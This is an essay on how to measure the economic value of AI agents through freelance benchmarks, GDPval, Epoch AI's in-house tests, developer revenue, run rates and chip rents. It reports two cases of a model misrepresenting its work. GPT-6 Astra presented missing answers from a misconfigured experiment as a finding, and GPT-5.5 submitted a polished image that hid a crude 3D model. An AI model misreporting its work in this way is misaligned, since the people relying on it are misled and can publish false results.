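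The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that each agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept the agent's work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. An agent gets no partial credit for a project that falls short of the client's standard.

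In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, found that 45.6% of the failures were of unprofessional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos and empty folders. Around mid-2026, a Scale AI researcher told HCAMag that scores were still below 5% after six months (*Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*).

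Scores rose quickly after that. In July the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better models don't explain all of the rise between October and July. The Center for AI Safety had also given the agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The July results are easier to compare with each other because every model had this help. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Opus. But Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the others only $50, because its tokens cost more.

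### Gradual progress on one scale, sudden progress on another

OpenAI's GDPval test covers similar ground but suggests steadier progress. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in *GDPval* from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experienced professionals designed tasks that would take a person four to seven hours on average, other experts and AI systems did them, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from AI. *GDPval* found that models had improved roughly linearly over time and that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

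The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA. *Behold Mythos!* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 ranked first on it. The blog CodingFleet gives ratings of 1932 for Fable 5 and 1890 for Opus 4.8. If these work like chess ratings, the 42-point gap means Fable 5's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons with Opus 4.8's.

The same two models were close together on GDPval-AA, but one completed almost twice as many freelance projects as the other. The tasks and budgets differ, but the scoring probably explains some of the contrast. Comparing two pieces of work gives credit for every small improvement, even when no client would accept the work. An acceptance test gives no credit for work that falls short, then full credit once a small improvement makes it good enough.

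The choice of standard also matters within a single study. Fortune (2026) reported on MIT research that graded AI work from one to nine, with seven meaning usable without edits. Models from late 2025 reached seven on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching nine never exceeded 50% at any task length. A buyer who needed only usable work could have delegated far more than one who needed excellent work.

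### Epoch AI's attempt to replace its own staff

Epoch AI is unusually well placed to judge whether a model's work is acceptable, because it is both the tester and the employer. Early in 2026, it tested models on three tasks, mostly from the job of one researcher, Anson Ho. The models failed all three. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a larger test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

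Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. But Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements first.

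One failure shows why partial success can be worth so little. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A colleague who used the write-up without checking the set-up would have published a false result, and checking it would have taken some of the time the model was supposed to save.

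In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models still didn't meet the employee standard. They weren't acceptable substitutes for staff, even though they had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Hong and colleagues, however, had removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it even as the organisation hands them more of its work. Reporting the number of removed tasks alongside the average score would be useful.

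### Does value jump when a task becomes delegable?

The freelance projects allow a rough calculation of when delegation starts to pay. Suppose a client tries an agent first, has someone check the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. This saves money if

pass rate × freelancer's price > cost of the agent + cost of checking

The average project on the Remote Labor Index was worth about $600. The table assumes that an agent costs $150 per project, which was Fable 5's spending limit, and that checking costs $50. The last row is hypothetical.

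| Pass rate | Average saving per project from trying the agent first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | −$185 |
| 15.8% (Fable 5) | −$105 |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | $48 |
| 80% | $280 |

In this example, the client breaks even at a pass rate of 33%, and the agent's value rises steadily from zero above that rate. The improvement from 2.5% to 15.8% is more than sixfold but worth nothing to this client, who shouldn't use an agent at either rate. Going from 41.3% to 80% makes the agent almost six times as valuable, even though the pass rate less than doubles.

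Clients would start using agents earlier if they could tell which projects suited an agent. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly. Length was a better guide to success in another test. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, agents passed 26.2% of assignments overall but averaged only 2.6% on the hardest tier, and often lost track in work with many steps. Clients will probably have to learn field by field what they can give to agents, which slows adoption even where the models are already good enough.

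A bigger change comes when an employer trusts a model enough to take people off a task. Some firms have done this for narrow kinds of work. *Vibe Coding* reports that the payments company Stripe adopts more than 1,300 code changes a week that contain no human-written code. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI, one in five American workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to someone else.

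Even if every task had a sharp threshold, a developer's total revenue could grow smoothly, because its models would reach the thresholds for different tasks at different times. Revenue would jump only if they reached the thresholds for many valuable tasks at about the same time. Hao and Merrill's γ describes this spread of minimum standards, and the freelance results give some indication of its shape. The best score rose by about 13 percentage points between October 2025 and July 2026, and by more than 25 points in the next four months. That would fit many projects having similar requirements, though the sample has only 240 projects, with a lot of design work, and can't represent the whole market. The rise in revenue after coding agents improved is better evidence that thresholds are clustered, at least in programming.

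Once a model is well past the threshold for a task, further capability adds little. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify Fable 5.2's price. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and built their own test around areas such as chip design and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to matter most.

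The return on training therefore depends on how much customers would pay for the tasks just beyond what models can do. A small improvement that crosses the next group of thresholds can earn much more than a large one that falls short of them.

### What the tests leave out

Most experiments keep the job the same and change only the tool. In Merali's second study, everyone had to produce their own report, including people whose model could have written a better one alone. A firm could instead let the model write routine reports and have its staff choose the questions, check the facts or talk to clients. Such reorganisation could make the same technology worth much more than an experiment suggests, as with electric motors, though the experiment also leaves out the cost of reorganising.

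Tests also measure the value of work at existing prices. The $600 average reflects what clients paid people to do the work. If an agent can do a project for $150, competition should push the price towards $150, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. The value of the projects that models can complete is therefore a poor guide to what developers will earn from them.

Merali uses the results to predict that AI will raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%), labour's share of their cost (57%) and the gain in workers' productivity (175%). But the third number should be the proportion of labour cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. Workers who are 175% more productive need 64% less time for the same work, and using 64% gives about 7%. Merali also assumes that the cost of running the models stays negligible and that the mix of tasks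 in the economy doesn't change.

The tests also omit liability. An evaluator who accepts a faulty floor plan in a test loses nothing, but a builder who uses it could lose a great deal. The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. A client would have noticed this only by opening the 3D file. The Center also built an automated judge, but it was no substitute for a careful person. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

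Checking a model's work can remain worthwhile long after the model becomes good at the task. If a check costs $50 and an unnoticed error costs $2,000, a buyer should keep checking until fewer than one delivery in 40 is bad. If the error would cost $200,000, the threshold is one in 4,000. In both cases, a person would still need to check every project from an agent that passed 95% of the time. The buyer would also want to know who pays when that person misses an error.

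Finally, every test uses a task that someone has already described. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that score better on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to be more useful, but they note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole job. The freelance marketplace Upwork had models attempt 322 jobs that freelancers had completed, but according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, it included only fixed-price jobs with a clear scope and excluded open-ended work. In many jobs, deciding what needs doing is much of what the employer pays for. Epoch AI's staff found the models noticeably weaker at open-ended tasks than at clearly defined ones.

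The same requirement also leaves out some demand. All 240 projects on the Remote Labor Index were worth a professional's fee to somebody, so the index contains no work that people wanted but couldn't afford. A small shop that would never pay $600 for an animated advertisement might pay $50. METR's developers may already be doing something similar when they take on jobs they would have skipped without AI. Comparing task times or counting replaced freelancers would not measure the value of that extra work.

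## What the developers' accounts show about revenue and training spend

A company's accounts count revenue from everything customers paid for, including work that no test measures. But they combine the effects of better models, new customers, price changes and business won from rivals, so they show how fast revenue has grown more clearly than why it grew.

Outsiders relied mostly on leaks and announcements until October 26, 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for July to September. OpenAI has not yet published a comparable filing, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the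 *Financial Times* verified them.

### Run rates since 2023

Anthropic and OpenAI announce run rates more often than revenue. Most of the Anthropic figures below come from a compilation by the investment firm InterCapital. The February 2026 figure comes from Willison (2026), and the October figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). You and Bye give the summer figures, the combined total for the end of 2025 and OpenAI's early revenue. OpenAI's spring figure is twelve times the $2 billion a month reported in SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*, and its October figure comes from Wheatley's *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (2026). Asterisks mark numbers calculated from the others.

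| Date | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI run rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $0.09 billion | at least $1 billion | under $2.5 billion* |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | under $6.5 billion* | under $7.5 billion* |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | $21 billion* | $30 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | — | — |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | $24 billion | $54 billion* |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | — | — |
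| End of July to August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | $131 billion* |

Recorded revenue is lower because it covers a whole period, not just the latest month. Anthropic recorded $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026). It recorded $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, slightly more than the $16.8 billion the company had shown investors in mid-October. OpenAI recorded $13.07 billion in 2025.

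Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts, which Willison (2026) quotes from Reuters Breakingviews:

run rate = 13 × usage charges over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscriptions

At the end of 2025 this calculation gave $9 billion, about twice Anthropic's actual revenue for the year. The higher number fairly describes a growing business in December, but it becomes a year's revenue only if customers keep spending, which they don't have to do. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

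The formula also multiplies accidental spending. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's story, first published by Axios, about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on employees' use of Claude. If Anthropic billed that by usage, this one mistake would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate, about 14% of the total in late May.

Growth figures can mislead in the same way. InterCapital reports that Amodei said the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026 alone, but by InterCapital's own figures the run rate slightly more than tripled. Tripling every quarter for a year would be 81-fold growth, so he was probably giving an annualized rate. Other figures have simply been miscalculated. In October the *Financial Times* corrected its estimate of OpenAI's run rate from about $68 billion to $50 billion, and AI stocks fell.

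Companies can also count the same sale differently. If a cloud company sells $100 of Claude use and keeps $25 as a fee, the developer can record either $100 of revenue and a $25 cost (the gross method) or $75 of revenue (the net method). If the developer spends $40 serving the customer, it makes $35 either way, but that is 35% of gross revenue and 47% of net revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI may not measure revenue the same way, so adding their figures together may be misleading. Comparing their growth rates is safer, as long as neither company changes its method or starts selling a very different share through partners.

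### Better models or wider use?

You and Bye ask whether revenue growth comes from better models or from diffusion. They think growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving, while growth from diffusion slows significantly after a few years. In their view both have mattered, and the important question is whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve.

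Adoption usually follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. Suppose today's coding agents could eventually earn $100 billion a year and need eighteen months to reach most of their customers. Their revenue would rise steeply and then level off. If agents that can manage whole projects arrived before then and opened a market worth $300 billion, total revenue would keep growing with little interruption. A chart of the total would look like one smooth exponential, though it was the sum of several S-curves. In this account, research determines when the next curve begins and adoption determines how quickly revenue rises along it, so adoption could be the binding limit in most months and research over most decades.

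The first big jump fits this account reasonably well. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 took the company to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, more than a tenfold increase, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. But it's hard to credit the whole jump to capability, because ChatGPT first ran on a refined version of models that programmers could already pay to use, and much of what it added was a chat window that anyone could understand. GPT-4 was a better model, but the revenue figures don't show how much of the jump came from that and how much from the chat window.

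You and Bye suggest that the second jump came when coding agents reached a critical threshold, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In early 2026, Epoch AI had noticed that Anthropic's revenue growth might be slowing, since it had been 7x a year since July 2025, down from 10x. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in one quarter, so the earlier slowdown did not mean that customers had all they wanted.

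The timing suggests that better models caused the jump, because firms' purchasing rules and habits are unlikely to have changed everywhere in the same winter. After the jump, revenue roughly followed an S-shaped adoption curve. Anthropic added about $3.5 billion a month to its run rate at the start of 2026, about $9 billion a month from mid-February to July, and a little over $5 billion a month from August to October. That last pace is about 8% a month, or 2.4x a year, which is still extraordinary for a company of that size, but the slowdown looks like the upper half of the curve.

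### Why Anthropic slowed down in the third quarter

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47% from July to September, after growing by 144% in the previous three months. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for this slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, and says demand for Claude Code and its other products may be close to saturation.

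Price cuts explain little of the slowdown in revenue growth. Anthropic attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters to discounts and lower prices for new model versions. Adding that revenue back would raise third-quarter growth to only about 51%, assuming customers would have used as much at the old prices.

Competition is a better candidate for explaining the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and also mentions claims that customers use less in the summer. If he's right about the models, the slowdown shows that revenue responds strongly to capability, which is nearly the opposite of saturation. But in that case OpenAI gained what Anthropic lost, and the industry's return on training could still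 be low.

Combining Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates roughly removes the effect of customers switching between them. The combined run rate grew by about $12 billion a month between April and August, and by about $10 billion a month between August and October. Anthropic's own growth slowed much more, so customers moving to OpenAI probably account for much of its slowdown. The comparison is imprecise because the OpenAI figures are rounded and come from different kinds of report.

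Customers switching from OpenAI explain less of Anthropic's revenue jump in early 2026. OpenAI's run rate rose from about $21 billion to $24 billion that quarter. At its usual pace of tripling each year, it would have reached nearly $28 billion. Because that shortfall was less than $4 billion and Anthropic gained $21 billion, most of Anthropic's new revenue must have come from other sources.

The combined series covers only part of the market. You and Bye cite an estimate that total generative AI revenue was approaching $200 billion a year, so Anthropic and OpenAI may also have taken business from Google and others. They are less likely to have taken much from Chinese firms, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of the six leading ones at about 10% of theirs.

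Parekh reports that Anthropic says in its filing that revenue growth will slow, possibly significantly, as the company gets larger and the market matures. This is only weak evidence that demand is saturating, because companies selling shares have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong, and few people would expect fourteenfold annual growth to last.

### A pattern that would separate the two causes

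If adoption drives growth, revenue should keep climbing between model releases, whereas if better models drive it, revenue should jump at each release and then flatten. New customers can arrive for either reason, so the clearest test would track spending by firms that signed up in the same month and had already finished setting up. Anthropic and OpenAI have the records to do this.

The filing's customer counts don't separate new customers from existing ones that increased their spending. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later, a 12.5-fold increase. Anthropic's trailing twelve-month revenue rose about thirteenfold over the same period. Average spending per large customer therefore seems to have stayed about the same, which suggests that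 the growth came from adoption. But the count would also rise if a firm that had used Claude for two years increased its spending from $50,000 to $500,000 because the model had improved.

You and Bye also offer a milestone for August 2027. They think that if benchmark scores keep rising quickly and Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by then, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capability froze then. Adding $10 billion a month would take the two companies to only about $230 billion by that date. They would reach $300 billion if they kept growing at the percentage rate of recent months, so the milestone partly tests whether another S-curve has started.

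### How spending divides

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from documents published for the companies' share sales in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of projections made in December 2025 and don't separate staff costs from other costs.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
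|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing power for serving | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.16 | $5.92 | $11.56 |

A developer has to pay for research before it has customers, while serving costs grow with use. This is probably why serving takes so little of Z.ai's budget and why the developer with the most revenue spends the least per dollar earned.

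Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, about 1.5 times the $2.7 billion it spent on serving. Under the rule derived earlier for a developer with customers waiting, the ratio of research to serving spend should equal the elasticity times the years a gain lasts. If gains last between 1.4 and 2 years, Anthropic's ratio makes sense at an elasticity of roughly 0.75 to 1.1. The OpenRouter data implied an elasticity of about 0.8 for a developer that raises its training spend alone, but only 0.2 when all developers raise it together. Anthropic's split was therefore reasonable for a company trying to take customers from rivals, but would be far too heavy on research if all the added revenue had to come from growth in the market. The split may reflect what Anthropic expected when it divided its chips, but it doesn't show that the expectation was correct.

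The filing may revise these figures. Its reported revenue and cost ratios imply that Anthropic spent about $7.5 billion on computing power and infrastructure in 2025, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown. The published accounts for 2026 combine the computing costs of research and serving, so the current split between them is unknown.

### Revenue against computing costs

Anthropic uses "compute efficiency" to mean its revenue divided by its computing costs. The next table shows the inverse, which is how much the company spends on computing for each dollar it earns. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the computing costs for 2023 and the third quarter of 2026 come from Epoch AI. The costs cover both research and serving.

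| Developer and period | Revenue | Computing costs | Computing costs per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.43 billion | $10.56 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 |
| Anthropic, fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2 billion | about $3 billion | $1.45 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.71 |
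| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.59 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $17 billion | about $1.30 |

Since 2023, Anthropic's revenue has grown about elevenfold a year while its computing costs have grown about fourfold. In the third quarter of 2026, however, computing costs rose about 75% while revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributes this to computing power bought on short contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year deals. Some of the increase in costs therefore came from higher prices per chip rather than more chips.

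OpenAI's revenue hasn't outpaced its computing costs in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing costs grow about threefold a year, and the company's revenue run rate also roughly tripled between August 2025 and August 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. The run rates above suggest 2026 revenue in the mid-$30 billions. If so, OpenAI would spend slightly more on computing power per dollar of revenue than in 2025. OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing, so its costs can rise without any change in revenue.

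Anthropic's customers now pay for its research. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $482 million of that on equipment. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the period came mostly from an accounting rule. Notes that holders could exchange for Anthropic shares gained value as investors raised their valuation of the company, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. It had raised $141 billion in its history and held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A shortage of money evidently didn't keep Anthropic from training more that summer, although it has also committed to very large purchases of computing power in later years.

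### Why this ratio is not the return on training

Dividing the growth of revenue by the growth of computing costs, both in logarithms, probably doesn't give a reliable elasticity from these accounts. The result is about 1.6 for Anthropic from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, which would make training a very good investment. It is about 1 for OpenAI in the year to August 2026 and about 0.7 for Anthropic's last two quarters. Customers' true response to better models is unlikely to vary that much between companies and quarters.

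One problem is that revenue also causes computing costs, because a developer has to buy chips to serve new customers, whatever brought them in. If a thousand firms finished their security reviews and began using an old model, revenue and computing costs would both rise without any new training.

Releases also come months after the spending that produced them. Anthropic's third-quarter costs probably included much of the work on Claude Fable 5.2, which brought in no revenue until November. Computing costs are growing fourfold a year, so they were half as large six months earlier. Comparing revenue with the earlier costs that produced it could therefore double the apparent return. Nobody outside the company knows the right delay to assume between spending and revenue, and it probably differs between a final training run and a new research method.

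Prices can hide a gain in capability or create the appearance of one. When Anthropic sells a better version for less, customers get more but the accounts show a loss of revenue. Part of the $600 million was lost this way. Conversely, a developer that has the best coding agent for a few months can charge more for it, which can raise revenue without a matching gain in capability.

Running models has also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while the computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6x. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work. A developer with customers waiting could have earned much more per chip even if its models had stayed the same. Some of that efficiency came from research, but not from research that made models more capable. However, when data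 centres are full, the value of a better model may not show up in revenue.

Competition probably distorts the ratio most. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, but within months it was earning more. Anthropic may have done better research, or it may have focused on programming just before that market grew quickly. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Part of its training spend therefore protects existing revenue, and the accounts can't show how much revenue it would have lost without that spending.

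The accounts are better evidence about average returns than about marginal returns. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $4.2 billion, which excludes the costs of employees' stock and donation matching. This profit, which remained after paying for 2026's much larger research budget, was about as much as Anthropic spent on research computing in all of 2025. But between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and adjusted profit by only about $0.3 billion, or roughly six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Much of the rest went to expensive short-term chip capacity, which Anthropic expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

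## Prices and rationing: are customers waiting for computing power

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid extra for computing power on short contracts, which a company normally does only when it needs chips immediately. If other buyers also needed chips urgently, there should have been usage limits, queues and rising rental prices for chips. Most of these signs pointed to a shortage, at least until the autumn. It is less clear whether developers lacked chips to serve customers or to do their own research.

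### Usage limits and a rented rival

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. Anthropic capped use during peak hours and, according to a source familiar with the matter, scheduled its training around those hours. OpenAI responded to the caps by saying it would double its own limits. The shortage was therefore worse at Anthropic than elsewhere, and a programmer who reached Claude's usage limit could switch to a rival with spare capacity.

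On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, it doubled the amount that Claude Code subscribers could use in each five-hour period and stopped reducing that amount at peak hours for its Pro and Max plans. It also raised the limits for Claude Opus on its API, through which other companies pay by the token to use its models in their software. The limits were probably due to a lack of chips, since Anthropic relaxed them as soon as it had secured more.

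Limits on subscribers are weaker evidence of demand than limits on API customers. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and would use tokens that cost $1,000 at API prices. If the developer stops them at $500, it loses no revenue and saves the cost of serving the rest. The subscriber wanted the other $500 of tokens because they were free, and might not have paid anything for them. When the developer refuses an API request, however, it loses a sale. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the shortage of computing power had also led Anthropic to shift towards charging by usage, which discourages people from using tokens they don't value.

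Anthropic could have shortened the queue by moving chips from research to serving customers. In 2025, research used about one and a half times as much of its computing budget as serving did. A developer that turns away paying customers while it runs experiments presumably expects the experiments to be worth at least as much as the lost sales, which in Amodei's toy model would be $3 for each dollar of computing power. The rationing therefore suggests that Anthropic expected a high return on training, though it may also have had chips that it couldn't easily switch between the two uses.

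SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 because it had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, according to a post by Elon Musk quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. It could have used Colossus 1 to serve customers of its own Grok models, but it evidently expected to earn more by renting the chips to a competitor. The deal is a sign of short supply for Claude and weaker demand for Grok, but it isn't evidence that the whole industry was short of chips. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power, although their share is growing.

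### What it costs to rent a chip

Chip rents avoid the problem with flat-rate plans, because the renter pays for every hour. The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. In the table, the 2023 prices come from a vendor's guide, emma's *The NVIDIA H100 in 2026* (2026). The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the B200 prices from the investor Tunguz (2026), and the October prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

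| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | H100 | On demand | $8–11 |
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Rental price index | $2.31 |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | Rental price index | $4.95 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

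Computer chips usually lose value as faster ones arrive, but the price of renting an H100 for a year rose by 38% in five months. SemiAnalysis says most observers had expected it to keep falling. Computing power had been somewhat easier to get in the autumn of 2025. Tunguz reports that by November new supply had reduced the premium for a B200 over the older H200 to 28 cents an hour, but by late April it had risen to $1.80.

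SemiAnalysis also found that on-demand chips of every type were sold out, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. This is about as close as outsiders can get to counting unmet orders, but it comes from one firm's contacts rather than the cloud companies' order books.

Posted prices can make the same market look quite different. In May emma called the H100 "no longer scarce" and listed offers from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. SemiAnalysis explains that on-demand sellers seldom change their posted prices, so in a shortage chips become unavailable before those prices rise. The $1.38 offer may have been real but of no use to someone looking for a thousand chips that week. Even in October, the advertised price of an H100 was 29% above the price in actual deals.

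Several of the sources that report a shortage also benefit from one. SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find chips to rent and sells detailed price data. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes an April memo in which OpenAI told its investors that "compute is now a product constraint". OpenAI had ordered far more capacity than Anthropic, and a shortage made that decision look wise. OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. The prices buyers have paid are more convincing than these statements. Anthropic's admission that short contracts were costing it significantly more is also more convincing, because higher costs make its shares less attractive.

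High rents don't prove that AI customers were waiting, because part of the increase came from supply. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier, and that server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or abandoned new data centres.

Developers also rent chips for training, often with investors' money. H100s are still good value for this. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by AI labs among the causes of the shortage. Its founder, Dylan Patel, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip rents for the same price whether it is used to serve customers or run experiments, so rents don't show which use was short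 of computing power.

Long contracts also make rents harder to interpret. Most rentals last at least six months, and the laboratories' largest deals run for four or five years, so the one-year price is set by the small part of the market that is available. A laboratory whose new data centre is late may pay very high rents for chips in the meantime, then stop renting when the building opens. The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents later in 2026, which could have happened because laboratories stopped renting in this way, even if customers' use was still growing, or because demand weakened.

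### Serving capacity and long conversations

Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce, to find out whether there were enough chips to serve customers. He assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6. To write each new token, a chip has to read the model and the preceding conversation from its memory. Long conversations therefore use much more capacity, and agents working through a large codebase have very long ones.

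| Length of input | Output tokens the chips could produce per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

His estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. There were easily enough chips for short exchanges, but possibly too few for agents with long inputs. This fits the events of the spring, when the developer that depended most on programmers was the one rationing its customers.

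Sevilla expected the shortage to get worse because capacity was growing about 3.4x a year and token use about 10x. But the token figure counts only tokens that providers had enough chips to process, so it measures growth in use rather than unmet demand. Much of that growth may have come from small models or from the summaries that Google adds to its search results. Sevilla calls his measures of demand imperfect for reasons like these.

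The capacity to run agents may be growing faster than 3.4x. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 4.6x in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6x. The two figures differ because the new index also counts memory and the connections between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These matter a great deal for agents and have evidently improved faster than calculation speed.

Even 4.6x annual growth in capacity wouldn't be enough if agents' token use kept growing tenfold a year, since demand would more than double relative to capacity each year. But Sevilla expects ordinary users to move to smaller models that match today's best ones, leaving the largest models for work that justifies their price. The shortage would then appear mainly as a high price for the best model.

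### Does cheaper output raise total spending?

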